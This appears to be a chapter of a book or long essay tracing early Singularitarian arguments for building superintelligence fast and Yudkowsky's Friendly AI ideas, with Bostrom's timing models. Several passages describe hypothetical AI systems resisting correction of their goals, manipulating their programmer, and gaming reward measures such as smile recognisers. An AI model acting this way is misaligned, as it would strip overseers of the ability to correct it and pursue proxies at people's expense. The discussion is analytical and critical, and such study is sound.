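3. Waiting leaves this choice unchanged, and about 150,000 people die on every day of the wait.
4. Governments that suppress a dangerous technology only hand its development to rogue states and terrorists.
5. So people should build superintelligence first, and as fast as they can.

Most of the argument for haste comes from Solidarity. Apotheosis adds the prospect of endless growth for everyone, and Nonsuppression rules out the obvious alternative of holding back the weapon. Yudkowsky also had a personal reason for haste. All four of his grandparents were alive when he wrote, and he wanted them to live until superintelligence arrived.

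### The race with nanotechnology

Most of Yudkowsky's arguments that superintelligence would eventually come concern very long periods. He thought that somebody would create an AI or re-engineer a brain within a thousand years, despite any safeguards, and that evolution alone would produce a superintelligence within a million. He also argued from the lack of any sign of aliens. If a species could carry on forever with minds like ours, an older one would already have filled the universe, including Earth. But superintelligences could fill the universe too, and he admitted that he could think of no outcome that fitted the evidence. None of this is a reason to hurry, because people who have a thousand years can spend fifty of them on preparation.

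Yudkowsky's urgency came from nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040, but thought there was an even chance of nanotechnology by 2010 or earlier. Without intervention, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He thought AI could catch up because money would speed it up relatively easily, whereas uploading was too far behind.

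He expected several powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as possible and to use them at once for blackmail or attack. He thought this would probably kill most people, and perhaps everyone. He argued that these weapons would lack the built-in limits of nuclear weapons, which make war less likely. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages the technology would go through. Still, he was sure enough to conclude that people could not risk being "picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got.

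This conclusion is reasonable if the forecast is right, because someone who faces near-certain destruction within ten years should accept a hurried AI with even a one-in-three chance of turning out well. But the forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and as of 2026 nobody has built the general-purpose molecular assembler that Drexler described. He acknowledged that progress might be slower, but he thought nobody could count on having until 2020. A group that cut corners on safety to finish by 2010 would have risked everyone's life to get ahead of a weapon that nobody has built.

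### Relinquishment and arms control

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had much the same fear but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. As The Register (2000) reported, he thought that destructive self-replication made them more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. Those weapons had required large facilities and rare materials, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse these technologies, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. Joy therefore called on people to "relinquish" research on self-replicating technologies.

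The Extropians' website published a reply to Joy within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought hard about these dangers. In October, Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response. Vinge had said much the same about inevitability in 1993.

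Yudkowsky gave four reasons for Nonsuppression. The practical one is premise 4. He also feared that regulation would spread, with a law on nanotechnology leading to laws on AI. It probably would, but that is an objection only for someone who already thinks nobody should regulate AI.

His third reason was that transhumanists disagreed about which technology would destroy the world. Some thought nanotechnology was the key to the future and that AI would exterminate humanity. If each camp sabotaged the other, both would lose influence to people with less foresight. A truce suits both camps unless one of the technologies is as deadly as its opponents believe, in which case the truce protects a project that would kill everyone.

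Yudkowsky's last reason was that he could not presume to know better than the people developing a dangerous technology. He compared suppressing such a technology to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. But someone who distrusts human judgement this much should also hesitate to create a superintelligence, which is harder to undo than a ban.

The history of arms control only partly supports premise 4. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, the kind of cheating Yudkowsky predicted. The Americans did not lose the Cold War by giving up biological weapons, but they still had nuclear weapons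 to deter an attack, and a single cheat with a self-replicating weapon might be enough to destroy everyone.

Yudkowsky gave the example that if the Allies had refused to develop nuclear weapons, they could have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. But the German project never came close to a bomb, and the Soviet Union built its first one sooner because its spies obtained the American design. Hurrying to build a dangerous technology before a rival does can therefore help the rival build it too.

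Yudkowsky's nonsuppression applied only to the development of dangerous technologies, and he was "fully in favor" of stopping them from proliferating. This distinction works fairly well for nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium is scarce and the plants that make it are hard to hide. But it works badly if knowledge alone is enough to make a weapon, as Joy feared, because publishing the research then spreads the ability to make it.

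Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took a position between Joy's and Yudkowsky's in *Existential Risks* (2002). He agreed that no ban on a profitable technology would prevent every breach, and that with self-replicating machines one breach could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, he thought governments should promote vaccines and delay biological weapons, and that defences against nanotechnological attack should be ready before many powers could launch one.

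Bostrom was willing to use much more coercion than Yudkowsky. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, that others would soon follow, and that destructive replicators were much easier to make than defences. He thought responsible countries should then agree to limit the use of assemblers for a time and monitor one another. If a country refused to join, they should pressure it and, as a last resort, use force.

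Yet he listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could advise them on policy and help them quickly build defences against nanotechnology. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making it easier to upload human minds. In 2002, then, applying differential technological development led to the order the Singularitarians favoured, with superintelligence before nanotechnology, though that order is safer only if the superintelligence is on people's side.

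### Conscience

Yudkowsky wrote that an intelligence "can have conscience" and that people could rely on it not to be "blindly destructive". The second claim doesn't follow from the first without further argument. When he explained Apotheosis, he accepted that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. Being destroyed knowingly rather than blindly would be no better for the victims.

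A weapon's lack of conscience is also less bad than it sounds, because a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, and the people in charge of it may have scruples or fear retaliation. A superintelligence with bad goals would act on them without waiting for anybody. Premise 2 should therefore compare the chance that a superintelligence would turn out badly with the chance that a superweapon would. Yudkowsky did not estimate the first chance but assumed it was low, which was most of what the argument needed to show. Soon afterwards, he came to believe that designers would have to build benevolence into a superintelligence.

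He also wrote that even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. This view is consistent, but it drops the claim that haste is humanity's best chance of survival, and such a Singularity would not have helped his grandparents.

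*The Plan to Singularity* has a similar gap. Yudkowsky defined success as at least one greater-than-human mind existing with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System. Taken literally, this definition would count an AI that killed every human and survived as a success. He softened it by adding that most Singularitarians wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that a war that killed billions would probably be at least a partial failure.

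### What a year of delay is worth

According to premise 3, people gain nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky argued that delay would not alter "the fundamental options". But researchers could use the time to make superintelligence safer, which may improve the odds of a good outcome even if the options stay the same.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how much such an improvement would be worth, beginning with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives.

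Extinction, however, would lose all of those lives. If the settled galaxies would last for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time and lose about as many lives, on average, as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should try to make the future safe and hardly worry about how soon it comes.

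This is a strong answer to anyone who counts possible future people, but Solidarity appeals to people who are already alive. Bostrom accepted that the conclusion changes for those who count only people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today could live to enjoy the new technology, extinction would shorten their lives by about forty years on average, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If some of them could live enormously long lives, they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

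In 2000, 150,000 people died each day. That came to about 55 million a year, or 0.9% of the 6 billion people alive. Suppose that only their lives count, that a good superintelligence would end these deaths at once, and that a bad one would kill everybody. A year's delay would then mean 55 million deaths, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points.

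This leaves out two things. The people who die during the wait lose only a chance of rescue, because the superintelligence might have killed them anyway. Some other disaster could also kill everybody during the wait. With both included, the smallest reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay is approximately

(d + h) × (1 − p),

where d is the share of people who die in a normal year, h is the chance that another disaster kills everyone in that year, and p is the risk from superintelligence that remains after the wait. If p is 50% and h is zero, the threshold falls from 0.9 points to about 0.5.

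The risk of a nanotechnological war changes the result much more. Yudkowsky's plan used a 30% chance of such a war as an illustration, which is about 3.5% a year if spread evenly over ten years. If the war would kill everyone and p is close to zero, the threshold rises to 4.4 percentage points, about four-fifths of which comes from the war. The case for haste therefore depended much more on building superintelligence before nanotechnology than on the 150,000 daily deaths.

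The sum also counts lives instead of years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old. If superintelligence gave each of them only ten more years, while extinction took forty from the average person, the threshold would fall from 0.9 points to about a quarter of that. It would stay at 0.9 if superintelligence let everybody live equally long, as Yudkowsky hoped. The sum leaves out pain and poverty, which favour speed, and future generations, which favour safety much more strongly. It also counts a death from disease the same as a death caused by a machine that somebody chose to build, though many people would think the builders had wronged their victims.

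A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time to work on safety. In 2000 hardly anybody was working on how to make a superintelligence safe, so an extra year might have achieved very little. To that extent Yudkowsky was right to doubt the value of waiting, but the lack of safety work was also a good reason to start it before building anything.

### Later models of the best time to launch

Economists and philosophers have since analysed this trade-off more carefully. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the single large risk of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers that accumulate while people wait. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make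 the world safer. A technique that lowers the risk might persuade such people to launch.

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom returned to the problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die each day. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He was replying partly to Yudkowsky, who had once tried to speed up the development of superintelligence but by then wanted a global ban on it.

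In Bostrom's simplest model, people can launch a superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without it, and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. The 1,400 years is life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. This result depends heavily on the superintelligence defeating ageing. If a good superintelligence would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

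People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r, the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. It produces these results:

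| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 1% | none | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If it is very fast, people soon have most of its benefit. If it is very slow, they would die waiting for it, so launching immediately maximises average life expectancy, even with a 50% chance of killing everybody. Few people would agree to this, which is a reason to doubt that average life expectancy is the right thing to maximise. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. When he allows for this aversion to risk, the best waits become somewhat longer.

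The model's death rate overstates the harm of short delays. A constant rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die every year. The actual number is about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the world's population, based on Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. With the lower rate, the best wait in the fourth row of the table rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The right wait is probably between the two, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

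The early Singularitarians did not consider that researchers can learn much more about safety once they have a system that is nearly ready to launch, because they can test it and use it to help with the work. Bostrom's more detailed models include this effect, with progress fastest in the first weeks and months and slower later. He therefore often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This partly supports Yudkowsky's hurry in the early stages, but not at the end.

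He also finds that the best launch time differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young people with comfortable lives. This is a further argument for speed on ethical views that give extra weight to the worst off.

Bostrom does not claim that his models support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls when superintelligence arrives. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, some of which repeat premise 4: work could move underground, to less cooperative countries or into military programmes. But he treats these risks as dependent on the kind of pause. A pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions needs no ban or enforcement, and it ends when a competitor catches up.

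Critics disliked the likely effect of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as well as its assumptions. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed, although the calculation leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered, but that it could be part of a better one. In a note introducing the paper's online version, Bostrom wrote that he had planned a second analysis focused on reducing the risk of extinction, but might never do it.

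Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient accepts the risk of an operation only for herself, while the builders of a superintelligence would accept the risk for everybody.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky wrote a long strategy for acting on the argument for haste. He announced it to the Extropians on New Year's Day in a post headed *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The target was a seed AI by 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

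In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that a mind was too complex for any one team with a realistic budget to build, so the plan relied on other people to do most of the work. Singularitarians would write the core of an AI system and publish its source code, so that volunteers around the world could test and improve it, as they had with Linux. Companies would then build products on it, and the profits would pay for better AI. He compared the core to the technical standards behind the Web, which a few people had designed and millions had used to publish content.

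He wanted AI to start as a quiet assistant to programmers, finding errors and making software cheaper to write. He did not expect these products to replace human experts, a promise AI companies had often made and broken. Information technology then accounted for half of US capital spending, so he thought making software significantly cheaper to develop would give companies enough reason to build an industry around the AI. Starting with programming was the most far-sighted part of the plan, since AI companies now use coding agents heavily in their own research. He also wanted to favour uses such as education over those that might cause mass unemployment before the economy could adapt.

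A non-profit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and the final seed AI, which would run on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky guessed that the institute needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. This was a tiny budget for an attempt to decide humanity's future, but it covered only the first steps and a couple of programmers.

He expected many people to oppose the project. It would be easiest with rich supporters in Silicon Valley, politicians who did not interfere, and supercomputer owners who either believed in the singularity or looked the other way. He doubted that the project could stay so quiet. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought Singularitarians should fight or evade the rules, and they might have to move the project to Australia or even China. Applied this way, Nonsuppression meant preventing the public from stopping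 an experiment in which they were the subjects.

Yudkowsky also made plans in case nanotechnology won the race. He thought people should then build space stations where some of the species could survive a war. They should also design a cruder seed AI in advance that could make up for its lack of intelligence with the huge computing power nanotechnology would provide. In case of a nuclear war, he suggested storing knowledge about AI somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia, so that the survivors would have a better chance in the next race.

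The plan to publish the source code of a self-improving AI conflicted with his own argument about rogue states. Publishing the code might have sped up the project, but it would also have given all its rivals a head start, including any small group that could misuse the technology.

Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete after he and his backers created the Singularity Institute in July 2000. A private research team would now build the seed AI in three stages. The Institute no longer intended to publish the code as it worked, and an AI industry might not be necessary. He said he changed the plan because he now understood seed AI better and thought it might need fewer resources than he had supposed. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. The new approach would have kept the program away from rogue states, but he did not give that as a reason for the change.

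## How benevolence became a design problem

The case for haste depended on the assumption that a superintelligence would probably treat people well. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought it would, because a mind much wiser than ours would find out what is right. By 2004 he expected a superintelligence to kill everyone unless its designers first solved a hard technical problem.

### Trusting intelligence

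Yudkowsky explained his early trust in the descriptive principle of Intelligence. He pointed out that a Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about ethics, and that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He believed that people had at least as many fundamental arguments still to discover. He thought that if humanity is too young to understand the ultimate grounds for its choices, it can rely only on respect for intelligence. He was sure there was at least one deep argument he did not yet know, and called this "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian".

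People who respect intelligence can easily come to trust it. He recalled once being "sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". By the April 2001 revision, he thought this only probable, and he did not know whether such ethics would take the form of kindness and love. He even considered that superintelligences might be right to break people up for their atoms. In that case, he thought, people who became intelligent enough to understand the issue would agree and commit suicide.

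The "Shiva-Singularity", in which people accept extermination to create something better, belongs to the same way of thinking. Yudkowsky ranked it well below endless growth for everyone, and he advised people to face the possibility partly so that it would frighten them less. People sometimes give their lives for what they value, such as their children, but this sacrifice makes sense only if the successor is better in some way that matters, and we know only that this successor is more intelligent.

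Both ideas need a premise that he did not state, which is that intelligence determines goals, so any mind that becomes clever enough will end up pursuing something good. The history of moral argument supports this less than it seems to. People who turned against slavery learned new facts and heard new arguments, but they already cared about other people to some extent, and they learned from the arguments what that concern required. The same arguments might not change the goals of a mind that had never cared about anyone.

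### A brilliant machine with a trivial goal

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) mentions a story that sceptics might tell about an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. In the story, the AI turns the entire Solar System into computing machinery and exterminates humanity along the way. The goal may matter to mathematicians, but it is trivial compared with the lives of everyone on Earth.

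The machine would need great skill at physics, engineering and predicting how people would try to stop it. It would know that people do not want to die, but would treat this only as a fact about obstacles to its goal. It would not be mistaken about the world, and more intelligence would only help it finish sooner. Anyone who thinks it is irrational has to show that it has a reason to care about people whatever its goal is.

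Yudkowsky gave a simpler example of how goals and knowledge combine. A mind that wants a wet sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire. When it learns about water, it will change its method, but nothing it learns about water bears on whether to want a wet sponge.

These examples show only that a machine could, without contradiction, have both great ability and a pointless goal. They do not show that anyone would build such a machine, or that its goal would stay the same as it learned. Still, this possibility is enough to refute the idea that intelligence alone guarantees a good outcome.

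Yudkowsky drew a more hopeful lesson from the Riemann story. The story alarms people, including sceptics, because they all immediately recognise the outcome as unfriendly. They must therefore already have the knowledge needed to make such judgements, and an AI that fully understood that knowledge might not need crude safeguards. The remaining difficulty was to make the AI act on it.

### Why human psychology misleads

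The design in *Creating Friendly AI* is meant to keep working however far the AI advances. Yudkowsky compared his approach to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes few drivers will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number will cross in heavy lorries. Like the engineer, he planned for a demanding case, in which takeoff lasts weeks or hours, the AI can rewrite its own goals and hide its thoughts, and nobody can switch it off. Designers therefore could not rely on keeping it stupid, deceived or locked up.

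He divided the designers' work into getting the AI to decide particular cases correctly, making it able to learn what benevolence is, and making it want to learn this. He thought any AI powerful enough to be dangerous would be good at learning in general, so he concentrated on making it want to learn about benevolence.

People find the problem hard to think about because they expect an AI to react as a human would. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if somebody punched a young AI in the nose. A human would get angry and hit back, but the AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. With more experience, it might work out that the attacker meant to damage it, and politely ask him to adjust his goals. To hit back, it would have to understand that people who expect retaliation are less likely to attack. Humans retaliate without needing to understand this, because evolution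 could build the instinct in small steps but could not encode the reasoning behind it in genes.

So an AI would not naturally resent its makers or rebel against them, but it would not naturally be kind to them either. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI controls a city's traffic and aims only to get vehicles to their destinations quickly. It might start running over pedestrians, without malice or fanaticism, because it had never considered that running people over was bad.

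This reasoning applies best to a mind that programmers write from scratch. Current language models learn from human writing and can reproduce the anger in it. Yudkowsky partly foresaw this in a footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from human literature, but that it might equally try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more.

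### Goals and subgoals

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI values a few things, which he called supergoals, for their own sake. It values everything else as a subgoal, a step towards the supergoals. For example, a person opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. If the office closes, the person no longer has that reason to open the car door.

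He showed with numbers how value passes down such a chain. Suppose the AI rates the result of doing A at 23.75 and the result of not doing A at 8.94. Doing A is then worth the difference, 14.81. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E is worth

0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29.

If the AI later learns something that lowers the value of A to 10.06, the value of E drops to 8.35. If E stops leading to A, E is worth nothing. The AI does not become attached to its methods the way people often do.

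This arrangement matters for safety because benevolence can be the supergoal on which every other goal depends. A Friendly traffic controller would reduce congestion because people want to arrive on time, so it would have no reason to do so by running them over. Its own survival would also be a subgoal, worth protecting only as long as this helped people. The danger is that programmers might include a goal such as fast traffic without making it depend on a higher goal.

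### Goals that may be mistaken

Everything then depends on the supergoals, and programmers will probably get them wrong. But an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop anyone from correcting them. Suppose it has three supergoals and a programmer wants to remove one. If it allows the change, its future self will work towards only two of the three things it now values, so by its present standard it is better to resist.

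Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mother and father. The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests, it ignores him because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. If he tries to fix this by giving it the higher goal of making him satisfied with its goals, it decides to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied with anything. In a better design, the AI knows that it has misunderstood instructions before. It reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm if it is right, but going ahead could be a disaster if it is wrong, so it checks with him first.

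Yudkowsky wanted the AI to aim at Friendliness itself, which any written description only approximates. The AI would treat its current description as a hypothesis, much as an astronomer treats a description of a planet, and it would treat what the programmers said as evidence. If its goal were instead whatever it had stored under the name "Friendliness", it could replace the contents with something easier and count the goal as met. If its goal were one particular written description, it would resist attempts to correct any errors in that description.

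He worked through an example in which the AI starts out 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It considers 100,000 possible worlds and how the programmers would respond in them:

| Programmers' response | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| They call it Friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| They call it unfriendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
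| They do not comment | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single remark from a programmer nearly settles whether an action is good, even if the AI initially held a strong opposing opinion. Silence counts slightly in the action's favour, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something harmful. As long as the AI is unsure about its goal, it also has a reason to keep the programmers able to speak, since they are a source of information about that goal.

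The weak point is that the AI trusts its programmers mostly because they told it to, which Yudkowsky admitted was circular. If the AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are badly deluded, no assurance from them can raise its confidence above 99.8%. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may have to doubt nearly everything they taught it. He concluded that programmers must never exaggerate to an AI, even to make it safer.

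He also wanted the AI to learn the reasons behind moral judgements as well as the verdicts. If someone proposed that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as other people's, most of us would refuse because we see no relevant difference between those people and anyone else. An AI that learned why people reject arbitrary distinctions could handle cases that a list of verdicts didn't cover, and it might also notice when its own programmers were making such a distinction.

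A harder problem is that the AI's willingness to accept correction depends on its uncertainty. An AI that believes it has learned everything the programmers can teach it about benevolence no longer needs to ask them. This is harmless if it has learned correctly, but if it has misunderstood what their words refer to, it will become confident in the wrong goal and resist correction. Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough to help, because the AI might be aiming at whatever signal changes the probabilities.

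### Keeping benevolence through self-improvement

A seed AI would rewrite itself many times, so a good initial goal would be useless if later versions lost it. Yudkowsky argued that a rule imposed from outside would not last, because an AI that saw no purpose in the rule would have no reason to include it in the next version. He therefore thought the AI had to understand and endorse its goals.

If an AI were benevolent, the reasoning that makes a badly designed AI resist correction would work in people's favour. Suppose a benevolent AI could make itself faster by removing its concern for people. It predicts that the faster version would do people less good, so it rejects the change by its present standard, without needing a separate instruction to stay benevolent.

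In addition to stability, Yudkowsky hoped for self-correction. He thought an AI with the right structure could repair mistakes in its goals and even in its makers' philosophy. He compared a mistake by the programmers to a typo. An AI that means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen corrects the q, because that letter was not part of its plan. It should treat an error in its own code the same way, by working out what its makers intended. Ideally, any competent team would then produce the same Friendly AI, and the programmers' personal opinions would hardly matter.

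The argument gives the AI a motive to stay benevolent but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. An AI that redesigns its own mind could change what it cares about by accident, and the altered version might see nothing wrong. Yudkowsky wanted enough redundancy to survive programming errors and even radiation that flips bits in memory, but he had no working system to test and no proof that the design would work. He also conceded that the AI needed some correct moral content to start from, which the programmers would have to supply.

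### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a simpler method in a 2001 article, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the trained recogniser permanently into more intelligent machines as the source of their values. These machines would learn to do whatever made people happy, out of what Hibbard called unconditional love for all humans.

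Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could satisfy the measure without doing what its designers intended. The engineers would train it on pictures of smiling people because they cared about the people, but the machine could learn only from the pictures. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, did not name Hibbard but predicted that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Similarly, an AI that people rewarded by pressing a button might fill the Solar System with computer memory to record an ever-larger reward.

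Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and no human mistakes a microscopic drawing for a happy person. Yudkowsky answered in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*, that training examples do not determine how a machine will classify things unlike any of them. A recogniser can classify every face engineers show it correctly and still give its highest score to something they never thought to show it.

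Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. In Hibbard's design, the machine values whatever its recogniser scores highly, so a superintelligence would look for whatever scores highest, even though it would know the difference between a drawing and a person. The highest scores might go to drugged or surgically altered people rather than smiley faces, which would hardly be better. In 2012 Hibbard himself proposed that an AI should base its values on a model of the world instead of directly on its observations. This makes it harder for the AI to succeed by fooling its own senses, but somebody still has to specify which features of the modelled world are valuable.

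Hibbard also had good criticisms of Yudkowsky. In a 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines, he complained that they gave no rigorous standard for terms such as "valid" and "mistaken". He also thought that the Institute trusted too much in AI researchers' good intentions, and that the public should control such machines through politics and regulation. This second objection applied to the whole Singularitarian approach, since even a perfect technical method would leave a few engineers deciding what happiness should mean for everybody.

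### Coherent extrapolated volition

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky gave his answer to the question of who should decide. By then he thought that keeping a goal fixed in a self-modifying AI was "relatively straightforward" in theory, and that the hard part was specifying any goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity. In the essay he set both problems aside and asked what the AI should do if somebody solved them. He considered this the most entertaining and least useful question in the subject. As an experiment, he required members of his mailing list to donate ten dollars to the Institute for every two days they speculated about the answer.

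Yudkowsky began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A does what he asked but does not help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and "extrapolating" to mean predicting that choice from a model of Fred's mind.

The proposal is that the AI should do this for every living human being. It would predict what people would want if four things were true of them:

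1. They knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
2. They thought faster, so that someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would find the simple method that another week's thought would reveal.
3. They were more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so his extrapolated volition does not include the murder.
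4. They had "grown up farther together", because people improve one another and nobody's character develops alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He did not think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thought it might justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Two days after drafting these rules, he decided they might make the system too hard to improve and should perhaps not be part of its starting design.

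He did not intend the AI to govern forever. Its first task would be to work out what kind of system people would want, which might be a completely different one or none at all. It could then rewrite itself or shut down.

Yudkowsky kept part of the principle of Intelligence here, since he still trusted wiser minds to know better. But those minds now had to be wiser versions of us, reached by steps we would accept. The Riemann machine is far more intelligent than any human, but it is excluded from the calculation because no one's wishes lead to it.

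### Why everybody, and why no list of rules

Many people who thought about AI morality suggested that programmers install a short list of principles. Yudkowsky objected that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if programmers transferred ten of them, the AI would ignore the rest, and it might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. Such a list would also make its writers' moral mistakes permanent. He thought that a civilisation that had once accepted slavery should expect to find that some of its present customs were just as bad.

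He defended including everybody by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. They would not listen if he told them to adopt his values, so the best advice he could give them was to distrust their present opinions, to extrapolate, and to include the whole world. They would want an atheist building the AI to follow the same advice, so he thought he should follow it himself. The argument is attractive because it gives nobody a special position. But it works only on people who already doubt their own wisdom, and they are not the most likely people to seize control of the future.

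Yudkowsky had also moved away from the individualism of the Extropians. In 2001 he described a possible future in which a superintelligence made it physically impossible to harm anyone without consent. By 2004 he was no longer sure that it was always wrong to influence people without their consent. He preferred to start with humanity as a whole, because people could later decide collectively to give each person complete independence, but once independent they could never vote to return to a collective system.

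Compared with the early Singularitarian call, this plan gives people more of a say, but only through the AI's predictions of what they would think, since it would not need to ask them. Someone who objected to the result might hear that a wiser version of herself had approved it. Yudkowsky saw this danger among humans, and wrote that people should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes when Fred himself protests. He thought an AI could work out such wishes much more reliably, but he denied that its conclusions would have any moral authority and said he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match them.

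### If people do not agree, or agree on something terrible

Yudkowsky expected agreement for several reasons. Some disputes depend on factual mistakes that more knowledge would correct. Others come from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up.

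None of this shows that human values converge. Two people may agree on every fact about animals and still disagree about how much their suffering matters, and learning more may only make each of them more consistent. Hatreds don't cancel out when most people hate the same small group. The result may also depend on how the extrapolation proceeds, such as whether people learn more or become kinder first. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting designs might lead to different stable results, and he did not mind as long as each was a good place to live. But the programmers choose the starting design, so they would keep much of the influence he wanted to take from them.

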